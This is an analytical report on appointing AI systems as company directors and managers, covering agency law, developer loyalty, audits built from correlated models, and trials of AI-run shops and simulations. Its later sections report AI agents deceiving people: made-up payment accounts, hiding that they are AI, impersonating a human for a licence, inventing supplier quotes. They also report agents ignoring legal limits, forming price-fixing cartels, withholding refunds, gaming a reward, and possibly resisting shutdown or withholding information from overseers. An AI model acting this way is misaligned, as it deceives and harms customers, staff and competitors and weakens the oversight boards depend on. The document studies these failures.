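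Nobody would have to translate each statute into code, because current models can already read laws and reason about them. The proposal would also impose legal duties on AI agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons.

O'Keefe and colleagues think the law should try to make AI agents lawful from the start and not rely only on punishment afterwards. They find a precedent in company law. States allow people to form corporations only for lawful purposes, and a director who intentionally makes a corporation break the law breaches a duty to the corporation.

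The proposal would help with fraud but much less with poor judgement. Buying overpriced steel and mistakenly closing a profitable product line are both usually legal, so a law-following managing director could still ruin the oven-maker.

It is also unclear how the system should act when the law is uncertain. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict how a court would rule. The prediction would have to exclude improper influences, such as bribing the judge or hiding evidence, or the system could conclude that almost anything was legal. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the system should follow a law's exact words or its purpose. Some laws may also be a poor guide to what AI systems should do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that an action can be harmless when a human takes it but harmful at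 the speed and scale of AI.

Strict obedience also causes problems. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. Lawfare notes that automatic compliance could apply rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. An AI managing director that refused every contract with a slight legal risk would sign very few. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent might sometimes take an action that could turn out to be illegal, and they care more about central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law than about obscure regulations.

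They think the case for requiring law-following AI is strongest in government, where officials are often immune from lawsuits, and they are unsure about requiring it elsewhere. The argument therefore applies better to Diella, Albania's AI minister, than to the oven-maker. Some workshop participants thought liability would give private companies enough reason to control their agents. Others doubted this because companies insure themselves against claims, and in the similar field of cybersecurity, insurers do not seem to have improved security much.

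Tests so far suggest that agents do not reliably follow the law unless told to. *ScrapeBench* (2026) gave six AI agents tasks involving websites that prohibited scraping, the automated copying of their content. With neutral instructions, the agents complied less than 5 per cent of the time. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) also found that agents tend to put completing the task ahead of legal limits.

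Website terms are far from the core of criminal law, and an agent that ignores them might still refuse to commit fraud. But a managing director deals mostly with ordinary commercial rules like these. O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying an AI agent in a high-stakes setting to show first that the agent follows the law, and all six agents would have failed such a test on scraping by a wide margin.

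## Whether rules made for human directors fit AI systems

Permissions can stop the oven-maker's AI managing director from overspending, but they cannot make it careful or loyal. Companies rely on bonuses, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of dismissal to encourage care and loyalty in human managers. Whether these measures would work on an AI system depends on how they work on people.

### The agency problem

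Much of the thinking behind corporate governance comes from an economic theory of delegation. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) describe an agency relationship as a contract in which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service that involves making some decisions. In a company, the shareholders are the principals and the managers are their agents, in a looser sense than the legal one. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. A managing director might overspend on offices, or reject a promising product because they could lose their job if it failed.

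Shareholders can reduce the problem by tying the manager's pay to profits, threatening dismissal, and monitoring, which for Jensen and Meckling includes setting budgets and operating rules. The manager may also spend money to reassure shareholders, for example on an independent audit. Jensen and Meckling call this "bonding". The manager will still make some bad decisions, and the harm from these is the "residual loss". Agency costs are the sum of monitoring, bonding and residual loss.

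Suppose the oven-maker has a human managing director. Its shareholders spend $100,000 a year on monitoring, the director spends $40,000 on bonding, and the director's self-serving decisions still cost the firm $160,000. Agency costs total $300,000 a year. Spending another $100,000 on monitoring would be worthwhile only if it cut the remaining loss by more than $100,000, so sensible shareholders put up with some self-serving decisions.

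Like human directors, an AI managing director would cause losses, but often for a different reason. Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that incentives address an agent's motivation, while the problem with AI agents is often competence. For example, a system that misreads an unusual lease gains nothing from the mistake, and a bonus would not help it read the next one correctly.

### Pay, penalties and dismissal

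Dismissing a human managing director ends the harm they are doing, and the prospect of dismissal deters them from doing harm. If a steel supplier offers the director a $60,000 bribe, the chance of being caught is 25 per cent, and dismissal would cost the director $400,000 in lost salary and future work, then the expected cost of taking the bribe is 0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000. This is more than the bribe, so even a thoroughly selfish director should refuse it.

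This calculation has no obvious equivalent for an AI system, which has no salary or career to lose and no obvious use for a bribe. Möslein, in *Robots in the Boardroom*, therefore expects AI directors to respond little to performance pay and personal liability, but also to be less inclined to divert a company's money or opportunities to themselves.

Dismissing an AI system can still end the harm if the board is able to remove it and replaces it with a different one. If the replacement is another copy of the same model with the same instructions, the fault will probably return.

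Fines and public disgrace are also more useful against the system's developer, which could lose customers over a scandal, than against the system itself.

Kolt cites the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that building an AI system to care about its own money would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. A system with its own savings would have a reason to take a bribe from a supplier. Kolt adds that a system that valued its freedom might resist being shut down.

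One lesson from the study of pay does carry over, because a board still has to tell an AI managing director what to aim for. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) discusses economists' work on jobs where employers can measure only some of the results. For example, mechanics who are paid for each completed repair may mislead customers about which repairs their cars need. Similarly, if the oven-maker tells an AI system to maximise quarterly profit, the system might cut back on safety tests, whose benefits take years to show. If the board has no comparable measure of safety, it may do better not to set a precise profit target.

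### Loyalty and the developer

The duty of loyalty in American agency law, as Kolt summarises it, bars agents from profiting personally from the principal's transactions, helping the other side in a deal, competing with the principal, or using the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes.

Rules on conflicts of interest were made for directors who have personal interests to set aside. Möslein concludes that these rules would matter less if directors had no such interests, but this overlooks the interests of an AI system's developer. As Kolt points out, the most advanced AI agents come from companies that want to make a profit, and their interests may differ from the user's. An agent might, for example, pass a user's confidential information to its developer for training new models.

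Suppose the oven-maker's AI managing director has to choose between three accounting packages, one of which its developer sells. The system might prefer that package because the developer trained it to, or because of an accident in the training data. The developer can also retrain the system later and change its preferences on many other matters, whereas a bank or a big customer may pressure a human managing director but cannot quickly change their character.

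Some of the loyalty rules should therefore apply to the developer. It could be required to disclose its dealings with the oven-maker's suppliers and competitors, keep the firm's data out of its other products and give notice before changing the model. The AI managing director would not take part in decisions that affect the developer's business, just as a human director with a conflict of interest normally would not. Delaware's draft places the fiduciary duties on an AI company's owner, but does not cover a developer with interests of its own.

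Kolt suggests a presumption of disloyalty, under which an AI agent would have to explain how its actions serve the user. This might expose crude favouritism, but language models can write a plausible justification for almost any purchase. A better check would be to give the system the same offers many times with the sellers' names swapped. If it keeps choosing whichever product carries its developer's name, the board has found a bias. The board could not run this experiment on a human director.

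*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) proposes using the principles of agency law in training to make AI agents better at serving the people who rely on them. This could reduce accidental disloyalty, but it would protect less against a developer that wanted a disloyal system, because the developer does the training.

### Deference to business judgement

Courts have several reasons for not second-guessing a careful, honest board. Judges are not business experts, and a reasonable risk can look foolish once it has failed. Directors who feared a lawsuit after every loss might also avoid risks that shareholders want them to take.

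Directors have to prepare properly for their decisions. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, who had approved the company's sale after a meeting of about two hours. Möslein notes that the directors' breach was their poor preparation, not the substance of the decision.

An AI director could too easily pass a test of whether its decision was well informed. It can process every document in a takeover within minutes, so the record would make it look well informed even if it had misunderstood the main contract. A court would learn more by asking whether anyone had tested the system on similar takeovers before letting it vote.

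The worry that liability makes directors timid doesn't apply to software, though it still applies to the people who choose and supervise it. Hindsight is also less of a problem, because an AI system's decision can be rerun without knowledge of what happened next, which is impossible with human directors. If a sale is disputed, an expert could give the same version of the system the same documents 1,000 times and count how often it approves the sale. If it approves only 300 times, the original approval was partly luck, and the company should have to explain why it relied on a single run. This test requires the company to have kept the documents and a working copy of the system.

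Judges would still be poor at choosing between business strategies, so they should defer to a board's reasonable decision to use an AI system. They have less reason to defer to the system's own decisions.

Möslein expects the law to rely less on judging directors' conduct afterwards and more on checking AI systems before their appointment. He thinks a "straightforward analysis" of a system's code would show whether it will follow the rules. This does not work for today's language models, because their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, set during training, that nobody can read as a set of rules. Checks before appointment still make sense, but they have to consist largely of tests, which may not cover every situation a system meets.

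### What holds the office

When a company appoints Maria Lopez as managing director, it is clear who holds the office, even if she later changes her mind about strategy. It is not as obvious where an AI system begins and ends. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) lists the technical components that determine a system's behaviour: the model and its version, the data used to adjust it, its tools, its safety filters and the computers that host it. A company can change any of these while keeping the others.

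One view is that when a company appoints an AI system as managing director, the model's weights hold the office. Two rival oven-makers that appointed the same model would then have the same managing director. In the United States, section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations, with exceptions for small companies and small amounts of competing sales. If lawmakers extended this rule to AI systems on that view, many competitors could not appoint the same popular model to these roles.

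Alternatively, the office could belong to a deployment, meaning one running system with its own instructions, records and access to accounts. This fits everyday usage better because the rival oven-makers would have separate managing directors. But the vendor could then replace the model while the managing director formally stayed in office. Delaware's draft has the same gap. At the opposite extreme, every exact version could count as a separate office-holder, but then correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions would leave the company without a managing director.

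The oven-maker could treat the deployment as the office-holder and list its components in the appointment. Any change to a component would need a test, and a change that substantially altered the system's decisions would count as a new appointment. To run the test, the board could keep the papers for 200 past decisions and give them to the system before and after each update. The old version's decisions may vary between runs, so the board should run it twice. If the two old runs differ on four decisions and the new version differs from the old one on 30, the update has probably changed the managing director's judgement. The board would then review the 30 decisions and vote on the appointment again.

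An urgent security fix could take effect at once, with the AI system's permissions reduced until the board had seen the results. A vendor can also withdraw an old model, which would remove from office every AI system that depended on it. The oven-maker's contract with its vendor should therefore guarantee enough notice to test a replacement model.

### One model in three roles

Suppose the oven-maker makes the same AI model managing director, board member and internal auditor. The managing director proposes a contract, the board member votes on it and the auditor checks it. Shareholders see three approvals, but these are not independent because they all come from the same model.

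Suppose one model fills three roles and, in each role, misses the flaw in 100 of every 1,000 flawed contracts. If the misses were independent, only one flawed contract in 1,000 would get past all three roles. But the model is likely to miss flaws in many of the same contracts in each role, so more would probably get through.

Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate the effect with a method engineers use for backup equipment, which separates failures with a common cause from independent ones. They assume that 90 per cent of misses have a common cause when the auditor is from the same model family as the system it audits. On that assumption, about 90 of the 1,000 flawed contracts would get past all three roles at the oven-maker. Ten more copies of the auditor would not catch these 90, because every copy would miss them for the same reason.

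Using another developer's model as the auditor should help, but probably less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli calculates how many independent votes a panel is worth as

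effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of voters and *r* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Kohli's comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. Adding voters hardly helps once errors overlap. Even at a correlation of only 0.1, according to *Odds Law* (2026), a committee of 1,000 is worth about ten independent voters.

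The table applies these figures to the oven-maker, assuming that each auditor misses 10 per cent of flaws. Kohli's correlation comes from a language task, so the middle row is only a rough guide to auditing contracts.

| Auditor | Flawed contracts, out of 1,000, that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| The same model as the managing director and board member | About 90 |
| Another developer's model, with a correlation of 0.391 | About 43 |
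| A fully independent auditor | About 9 |

AI models also make overlapping errors in tasks closer to a director's work. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for typical human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent right.

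Some of these models are now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models overlapped more, so the mistakes newer models still make may be no more independent.

There is less evidence that models favour their own work. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for faulty reasoning behind correct answers. GPT-5.2 flagged 35.3 per cent of its own solutions, while the two other auditors flagged only 21.6 per cent of them, so it was stricter with its own work than they were, although it flagged more of other models' solutions (41.9 per cent). *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found no favouritism towards a judge's own model family large enough to matter. The oven-maker therefore has more reason to worry about shared blind spots than about bias.

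An outside model may also be a poor auditor. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) got better results by choosing a different auditor for each type of bias than by always using the same one. The oven-maker could plant flawed contracts among the real ones and choose the auditor that caught the most of those its managing director had missed.

Human boards are not fully independent either, since directors often have similar careers and rely on the same management reports. But a human who checks a contract from scratch shares no software with the AI system. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore give such a check their highest grade for technical independence, though they accept that the human and the system may both get a difficult contract wrong.

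### Overseeing a more capable manager

Boards have always supervised people who know more than they do. Kolt cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's point that principals often choose agents for their specialised knowledge and so can never fully check their work. A board that doubts its finance director's tax plan can hire another accountant with roughly the same expertise to assess the plan and explain it in ordinary language.

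That remedy is weaker if the AI managing director is faster and more expert than any human the board could hire. Kolt quotes the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price on the "basic tautological challenge" of asking people to monitor systems built to outperform them. If the system rejects an attractive factory site for a reason that no engineer can follow, the board can only trust the decision or overrule it without understanding it. Another AI system could check the reasoning, but it might miss the same errors.

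In one respect, supervising an AI system may be easier than supervising a human manager. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an economic model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which a well-informed boss can discourage a subordinate from doing research. For example, a human manager who expects the board to overrule them may not bother to investigate ten possible factory sites. The board might get better proposals by staying uninformed, but it would then give up real authority and keep only formal authority.

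An AI managing director has no obvious reason to work less hard when the board is watching, so the board can ask to see everything. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a more strategic system might withhold information that people need to stop it. The board should therefore get its most important figures directly from the bank, customers and staff.

### Firms as directors

Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson, two American law professors, want to let companies hire a firm to act as their board. In *Boards-R-Us*, a summary of their proposal, Henderson (2013) compares the rule that directors must be individual humans to a hypothetical law requiring every lawyer to work alone. Clients would lose the expertise and shared resources of law firms, and Henderson thinks companies suffer a similar loss under the current rule. A typical board has about ten part-time members, who often depend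 on the managers for information.

A "board service provider" could employ specialists and build a reputation across many companies. If investors could buy its shares, their price would give some indication of how well it governed. Henderson also thinks that courts may be more willing to enforce fiduciary duties against a firm than against individuals. He notes that the law already allows any legal person to be the general partner of a partnership, a role much like a board's.

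The proposal to let firms serve as directors would end the rule that a director must be human, but it does not clearly support AI directors, because a firm has people behind it who respond to ordinary incentives. Suppose a provider charges 50 companies $200,000 a year each. If a scandal at one client drives away ten clients in total, the provider loses $2 million a year, and its partners and employees may lose bonuses or jobs. They therefore have a reason to prevent the scandal, and an AI system sitting on the board by itself would lack that reason.

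A provider could use AI systems for most of its work while remaining the legal director. The oven-maker would get a director with assets, and the provider would have to answer for its choice of system. This would fix some of the problems with sanctions and loyalty, as long as the provider had enough money to pay damages and people able to supervise the system. But if it used one model for all 50 boards, one blind spot could affect every client. And if the provider had no staff and an AI system ran it, Henderson's precedent would no longer help.

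Hiring a firm to serve as a company's board would not necessarily strengthen shareholders. Henderson and Bainbridge say in *Boards-R-Us* that managers could also use the arrangement to increase their own power, and that the effect would depend largely on who could choose and dismiss the firm. Möslein reports that the British Parliament, by contrast, legislated in 2015 to ban companies from being directors, with possible exceptions, but had not brought the ban into force when he wrote.

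### The case for the comparison

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the best defence of comparing AI systems with human agents. No contract can cover every situation, because people cannot foresee everything and writing more clauses costs money. Developers have the same difficulty when they specify goals for AI systems. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the system circled, hitting targets, without finishing the race.

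They accept that humans and AI systems differ in a "seemingly critical" way, since humans come with their own interests while developers choose an AI system's goals. But they reply that the goal a developer specifies may still differ from what people want, and the system and its users can then work against each other much as a self-interested manager and the shareholders do. The comparison therefore requires only a mismatch of goals, not a selfish system.

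Human contracts also rely on unwritten terms. If a company pays a worker to carry boxes across a room and a vase is in the way, the worker walks round it. The contract does not mention vases, but the worker knows that breaking one could lead to a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can work out such unwritten terms from a society's laws and customs.

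Language models have since made much of this possible. They can recognise that people dislike broken vases, and an AI managing director would recognise that customers expect ovens not to catch fire. But recognising a norm does not guarantee following it, as agents showed when they scraped websites against the owners' terms. Human contracts are also enforced with penalties, which work poorly on AI systems.

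Changing the terms of a role is usually easier with an AI system than with a human director. A human managing director with a three-year contract can demand compensation if the board wants to change the job. The oven-maker can normally change its AI system's instructions without paying the system anything. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a very capable, strategic system might have to be "bought out" of its old goal, but they treat this as speculative.

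Kolt defends the comparison more cautiously, arguing that agency theory and agency law identify the right problems, such as hidden information, unclear authority, divided loyalty and agents that appoint other agents. But the usual solutions may fail for AI agents, so Kolt calls for new ways to track them and for rules that divide liability among the people who build, operate and use them.

Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, argues more radically that companies have never been very human. Watson traces the modern corporation to the English East India Company, whose charter of 1657 made its capital permanent. Its directors came to control that capital independently of the stockholders. Modern directors likewise serve a goal they did not choose, usually the growth of the company's capital, and people in large organisations often do things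 they would consider wrong at home. Watson therefore regards replacing directors with AI as "an incremental change".

Watson is right that human directors are a weak guarantee that a company will act ethically. But a director who learns that the firm's ovens are dangerous can resign or go to the police, and may face prison for hiding the danger. Even if directors seldom resign or report a danger, the possibility that they will makes it riskier for others to ask them to break the law. Replacing every director with an AI system would remove that check unless someone else in the company knew as much and could be punished in the same way.

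Watson also argues that shareholders should be liable for the harm their companies do, whether humans or algorithms run them. This would give shareholders a strong reason to supervise an AI managing director. Watson's approach is close to the opposite of Delaware's proposed liability shield.

### Devices that do not depend on motives

Pay, fines, disgrace and the duty of loyalty are better applied to the people around an AI office-holder, including its developer, its owner and the accountable person. Several other mechanisms work even if the office-holder has nothing to gain or lose.

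Having one person propose a decision and another approve it gives the company a second chance to notice a mistake. With human managers, it also makes theft harder, because two people have to cooperate. With AI systems, the separation is less useful if the proposer and approver tend to make the same mistakes, so the oven-maker should not use the same model for both.

Rules that reserve certain decisions for shareholders also suit AI systems well. If selling a factory requires the shareholders' consent, their formal authority is the same whether the managing director is greedy, mistaken or indifferent. When an AI system holds that role, the shareholders still need advice from someone else, or they may approve whatever it recommends.

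An outside audit works even if the AI system has no motives, because the auditor has them. But hiring an outside firm is not enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence, then take the lowest grade as the overall one. In their model, a conventional internal audit that uses a human team, a second AI agent and the provider's logs finds only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure depends on assumed values, but whatever those values are, the audit finds nothing in half the classes of fault.

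*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about audits of leading AI developers, says that auditors should not depend heavily on one client's fees and warns that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused problems in other industries. The oven-maker's shareholders should therefore appoint the auditor, who would use a different model and get payment records directly from the bank.

Fixed terms serve a different purpose for AI systems than for human directors. A human director who wants re-election has a reason to perform well as the vote approaches, whereas an AI system has no obvious interest in another term. But a fixed term still forces the board to review the system. If the oven-maker appoints an AI managing director for 12 months and the system's permissions expire on the last day, it cannot stay in office merely because nobody reviewed it. Before renewing, the board could compare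 the system's record with newer systems and human candidates. The board would also need someone ready to take over if it voted against renewal.

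## How AI systems have performed when given a business to run

A board deciding whether to renew an AI managing director's term would want to know how often such systems make mistakes and how often they misbehave. SKAI and Diella provide little evidence because neither has a record of decisions that outsiders could check. Most of the evidence comes from small shops. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, helped set up all of those in the table.

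| Business | Model | What the AI system controlled | What humans did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's office, about a month in spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Stock, prices and replies to customers | Restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler |
| The same business in three cities, later in 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | The same, with better tools and an AI chief executive | Confirmed purchases, made deliveries and sorted out trouble |
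| Andon Market, San Francisco, since April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, later Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | A $100,000 budget, purchasing, prices, hiring and shifts | Employed the staff, monitored the system and reviewed a dismissal |
| Andon Café, Stockholm, since spring 2026 | An OpenAI model by November | Budget, menu, ordering and hiring | Served customers and corrected some orders |

### Project Vend

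Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had an AI nicknamed Claudius run a shop in its office, under the name Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, but it lost money. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, Claudius was good at finding suppliers and refused requests for harmful goods. But it passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

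Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods. One customer pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic's staff made little sense when they made up 99 per cent of the customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Telling the system about a mistake therefore did not reliably correct it.

At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next day it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The episode soon ended, but Anthropic could not explain what had triggered it.

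The second phase went much better. Newer models ran machines in San Francisco, New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare, according to Anthropic's December update, *Project Vend* (2025). One of the most effective changes was a simple procedure requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a human had to confirm each purchase. The sums were small, with total sales of just over $14,000 across Andon Labs' network of seven vending machines, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

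Anthropic and Andon Labs also put an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the business more per sale than a discount would have. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite its chief executive, and notes that Cash and Claudius shared many blind spots because they ran on the same model.

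For example, an engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Both systems were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, although this was below California's minimum wage and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. The AI chief executive missed both mistakes, which were caught by humans who happened to be reading the messages.

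Claudius was also bad at judging who was entitled to give it orders. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, staff persuaded it that a colleague, Mihir, had been elected chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to reinstate Cash. Wall Street Journal reporters then tested a similar pair of agents with a starting balance of $1,000. Futurism reports that the agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. An AI manager has also accepted forged board papers as genuine.

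An AI office-holder therefore needs a way to authenticate its instructions. A board could sign each resolution digitally, much as South and colleagues propose for delegated authority. Software outside the AI system should check the signature, because a customer might persuade the AI system to skip the check.

### A shop and a café in 2026

Andon Labs gave its next agent, Luna, a full-sized shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Luna chose the stock, interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay whatever Luna decides.

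After five months, just over $60,000 of Luna's $100,000 remained. The shop had taken about $20,000 in sales, and the AI model had cost about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The true loss is probably larger than the $40,000 fall in the balance. With $20,000 of sales, that fall implies spending of about $60,000. Five months' rent would be $37,500 and the AI model cost $20,000, which leaves $2,500 for stock and two full-time salaries. Unless the landlord waived some of the rent, Andon Labs must have paid some costs separately.

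Luna's most obvious commercial mistake was its pricing, such as charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. It was also too lenient as a manager. It wrote an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* recounts that Luna excused each incident until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the staff handbook. Luna then proposed a verbal warning, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Staff at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

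IBTimes UK's *AI Boss Fires Employee for Being Late 17 Out of 23 Shifts* identifies poor memory as one of the main causes of Luna's mistakes and reports that Luna also forgot to schedule anyone for the shop's opening. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes an Andon Labs program that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. Such a program can easily flag a forbidden purchase, but it is harder to design one that detects when a warning has not been sent. Andon Labs has also had to step in several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law.

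The café in Stockholm started well under its AI manager, Mona. Mona hired two baristas, and first-week sales came to 10,000 kronor (about $1,068). Two weeks after the opening, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI model cost at least as much as the café took in. A board that had reviewed Mona after two weeks might well have given it more power.

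One reason for the decline may be that Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food over the summer because some was going to waste. Customers who came in for lunch then walked out, according to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. If that is right, Mona made the same kind of mistake as a manager with a badly chosen bonus, by reducing waste that was easy to count while losing customers who did not appear in the sales records because they bought nothing.

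Both agents also deceived people, in ways that better memory would not have prevented. Luna did not always tell job applicants that it was an AI system, and told an Andon Labs employee that disclosing this would "likely deter good applicants". Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee when it applied for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials to give priority to a human.

The losses are weaker evidence of poor management than the mistakes. Nobody ran an identical shop or café with a human manager, and many new shops lose money in their first year. A human manager might also have struggled with Luna's rent, but probably would not have ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, as Mona did.

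### A simulated year of trading

Simulations make comparison easier because every model gets the same business. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year without human help. It has to deal with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs.

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* uses this figure to argue that even the top models capture only a small fraction of what a skilled person could earn. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an estimate, not the result of people playing the game. The gap is also closing, as GPT-6 Astra beat the record Opus 5 held in July by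 more than $4,300 within two months.

Andon Labs runs a competition, Vending-Bench Arena, in which several models operate vending machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay each other. In a July round, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. These balances do not show how each model earned its money.

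Opus 5 behaved worst of the three. It made up competing quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and it broke 11 truces with competitors, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. Over six runs it paid customers $8.54 in refunds, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and carried no clear penalty. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), the models could report misconduct to management, but every report received the same automatic reply and nobody acted on any of them.

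It is unclear whether misconduct increases profit. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the larger refunds and still won, but Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier Claude models and earned less. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more money in the company's tests. A board that chose its managing director by profit alone could therefore choose a less honest model.

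A model's conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a competing offer and, in some of the company's other business simulations, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In July the same model was running Luna's shop. An employee promised to be half an hour late but opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded "no issue". The model's instructions in the simulation were that only its bank balance counted, while in the shop it exchanged messages with a real employee. Either difference might explain the change, so a company should test a model with the instructions it will have in the job.

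### An AI board and six human boards

Running a shop involves hundreds of small decisions, whereas a board makes a few large ones after a discussion. Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment that compared six boards of human executives with one board of AI agents. All seven had the same agenda and business case for a two-hour meeting. The AI agents followed ordinary board procedure and used a structured memory to keep track of the discussion, according to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*

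Independent experts and AI assessors then judged the boards on eight criteria:

- the quality of the decision
- how easily the company could carry it out
- how much the directors learned from each other
- participation
- the use of facts
- the fairness of the process
- the depth of the discussion
- the chair's performance.

The AI board did better than the human directors in almost every area assessed. Assessors complained that the human directors kept going over the options and made little use of the papers, while the AI board cited figures from them and set out next steps (Stern, 2026, *Aye, robot*). The AI board was weaker on the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust.

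The criteria assess how well a meeting is run, but a well-run meeting can still reach a bad decision. Nobody carried out any of the seven decisions to see which worked. There was only one AI board and one case, so the result could also depend on how well that case suited the software. The directors worked from papers the researchers gave them, whereas real directors also have to ask what managers have left out.

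The AI board's efficiency may have been a weakness. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared human group chats with discussions among AI agents on the same reasoning problems. The AI groups followed the majority more often, shared less of the information that only one member had, and settled on an answer sooner. A member with the right answer usually had to repeat it early on to persuade the others. Assessors could easily mistake early agreement for decisiveness, especially if nobody knows the right answer.

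Shekshnia and Yakubovich would use an AI board to rehearse a discussion or test a plan beforehand, not to replace human directors. This is a good use of its strengths because the human board can ignore the rehearsal. Yakubovich also warned that one mistake by an AI system can escalate quickly, so companies need people in the right places to catch it.

Earlier research suggests that AI systems have particular trouble with unexpected events. In a 2024 experiment with 344 participants, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, AI and human players acted as chief executives in a business simulation. The AI mostly did better, but it handled sudden shocks badly and the game's virtual board dismissed it sooner than the human players, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Largely Beat Human CEOs in an Experiment*. Models have improved greatly since then. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how AI chief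 executives divide resources, but it uses invented companies and has no human results for comparison, so it cannot show whether models now match human executives.

### Takeover bids and conflicts of interest

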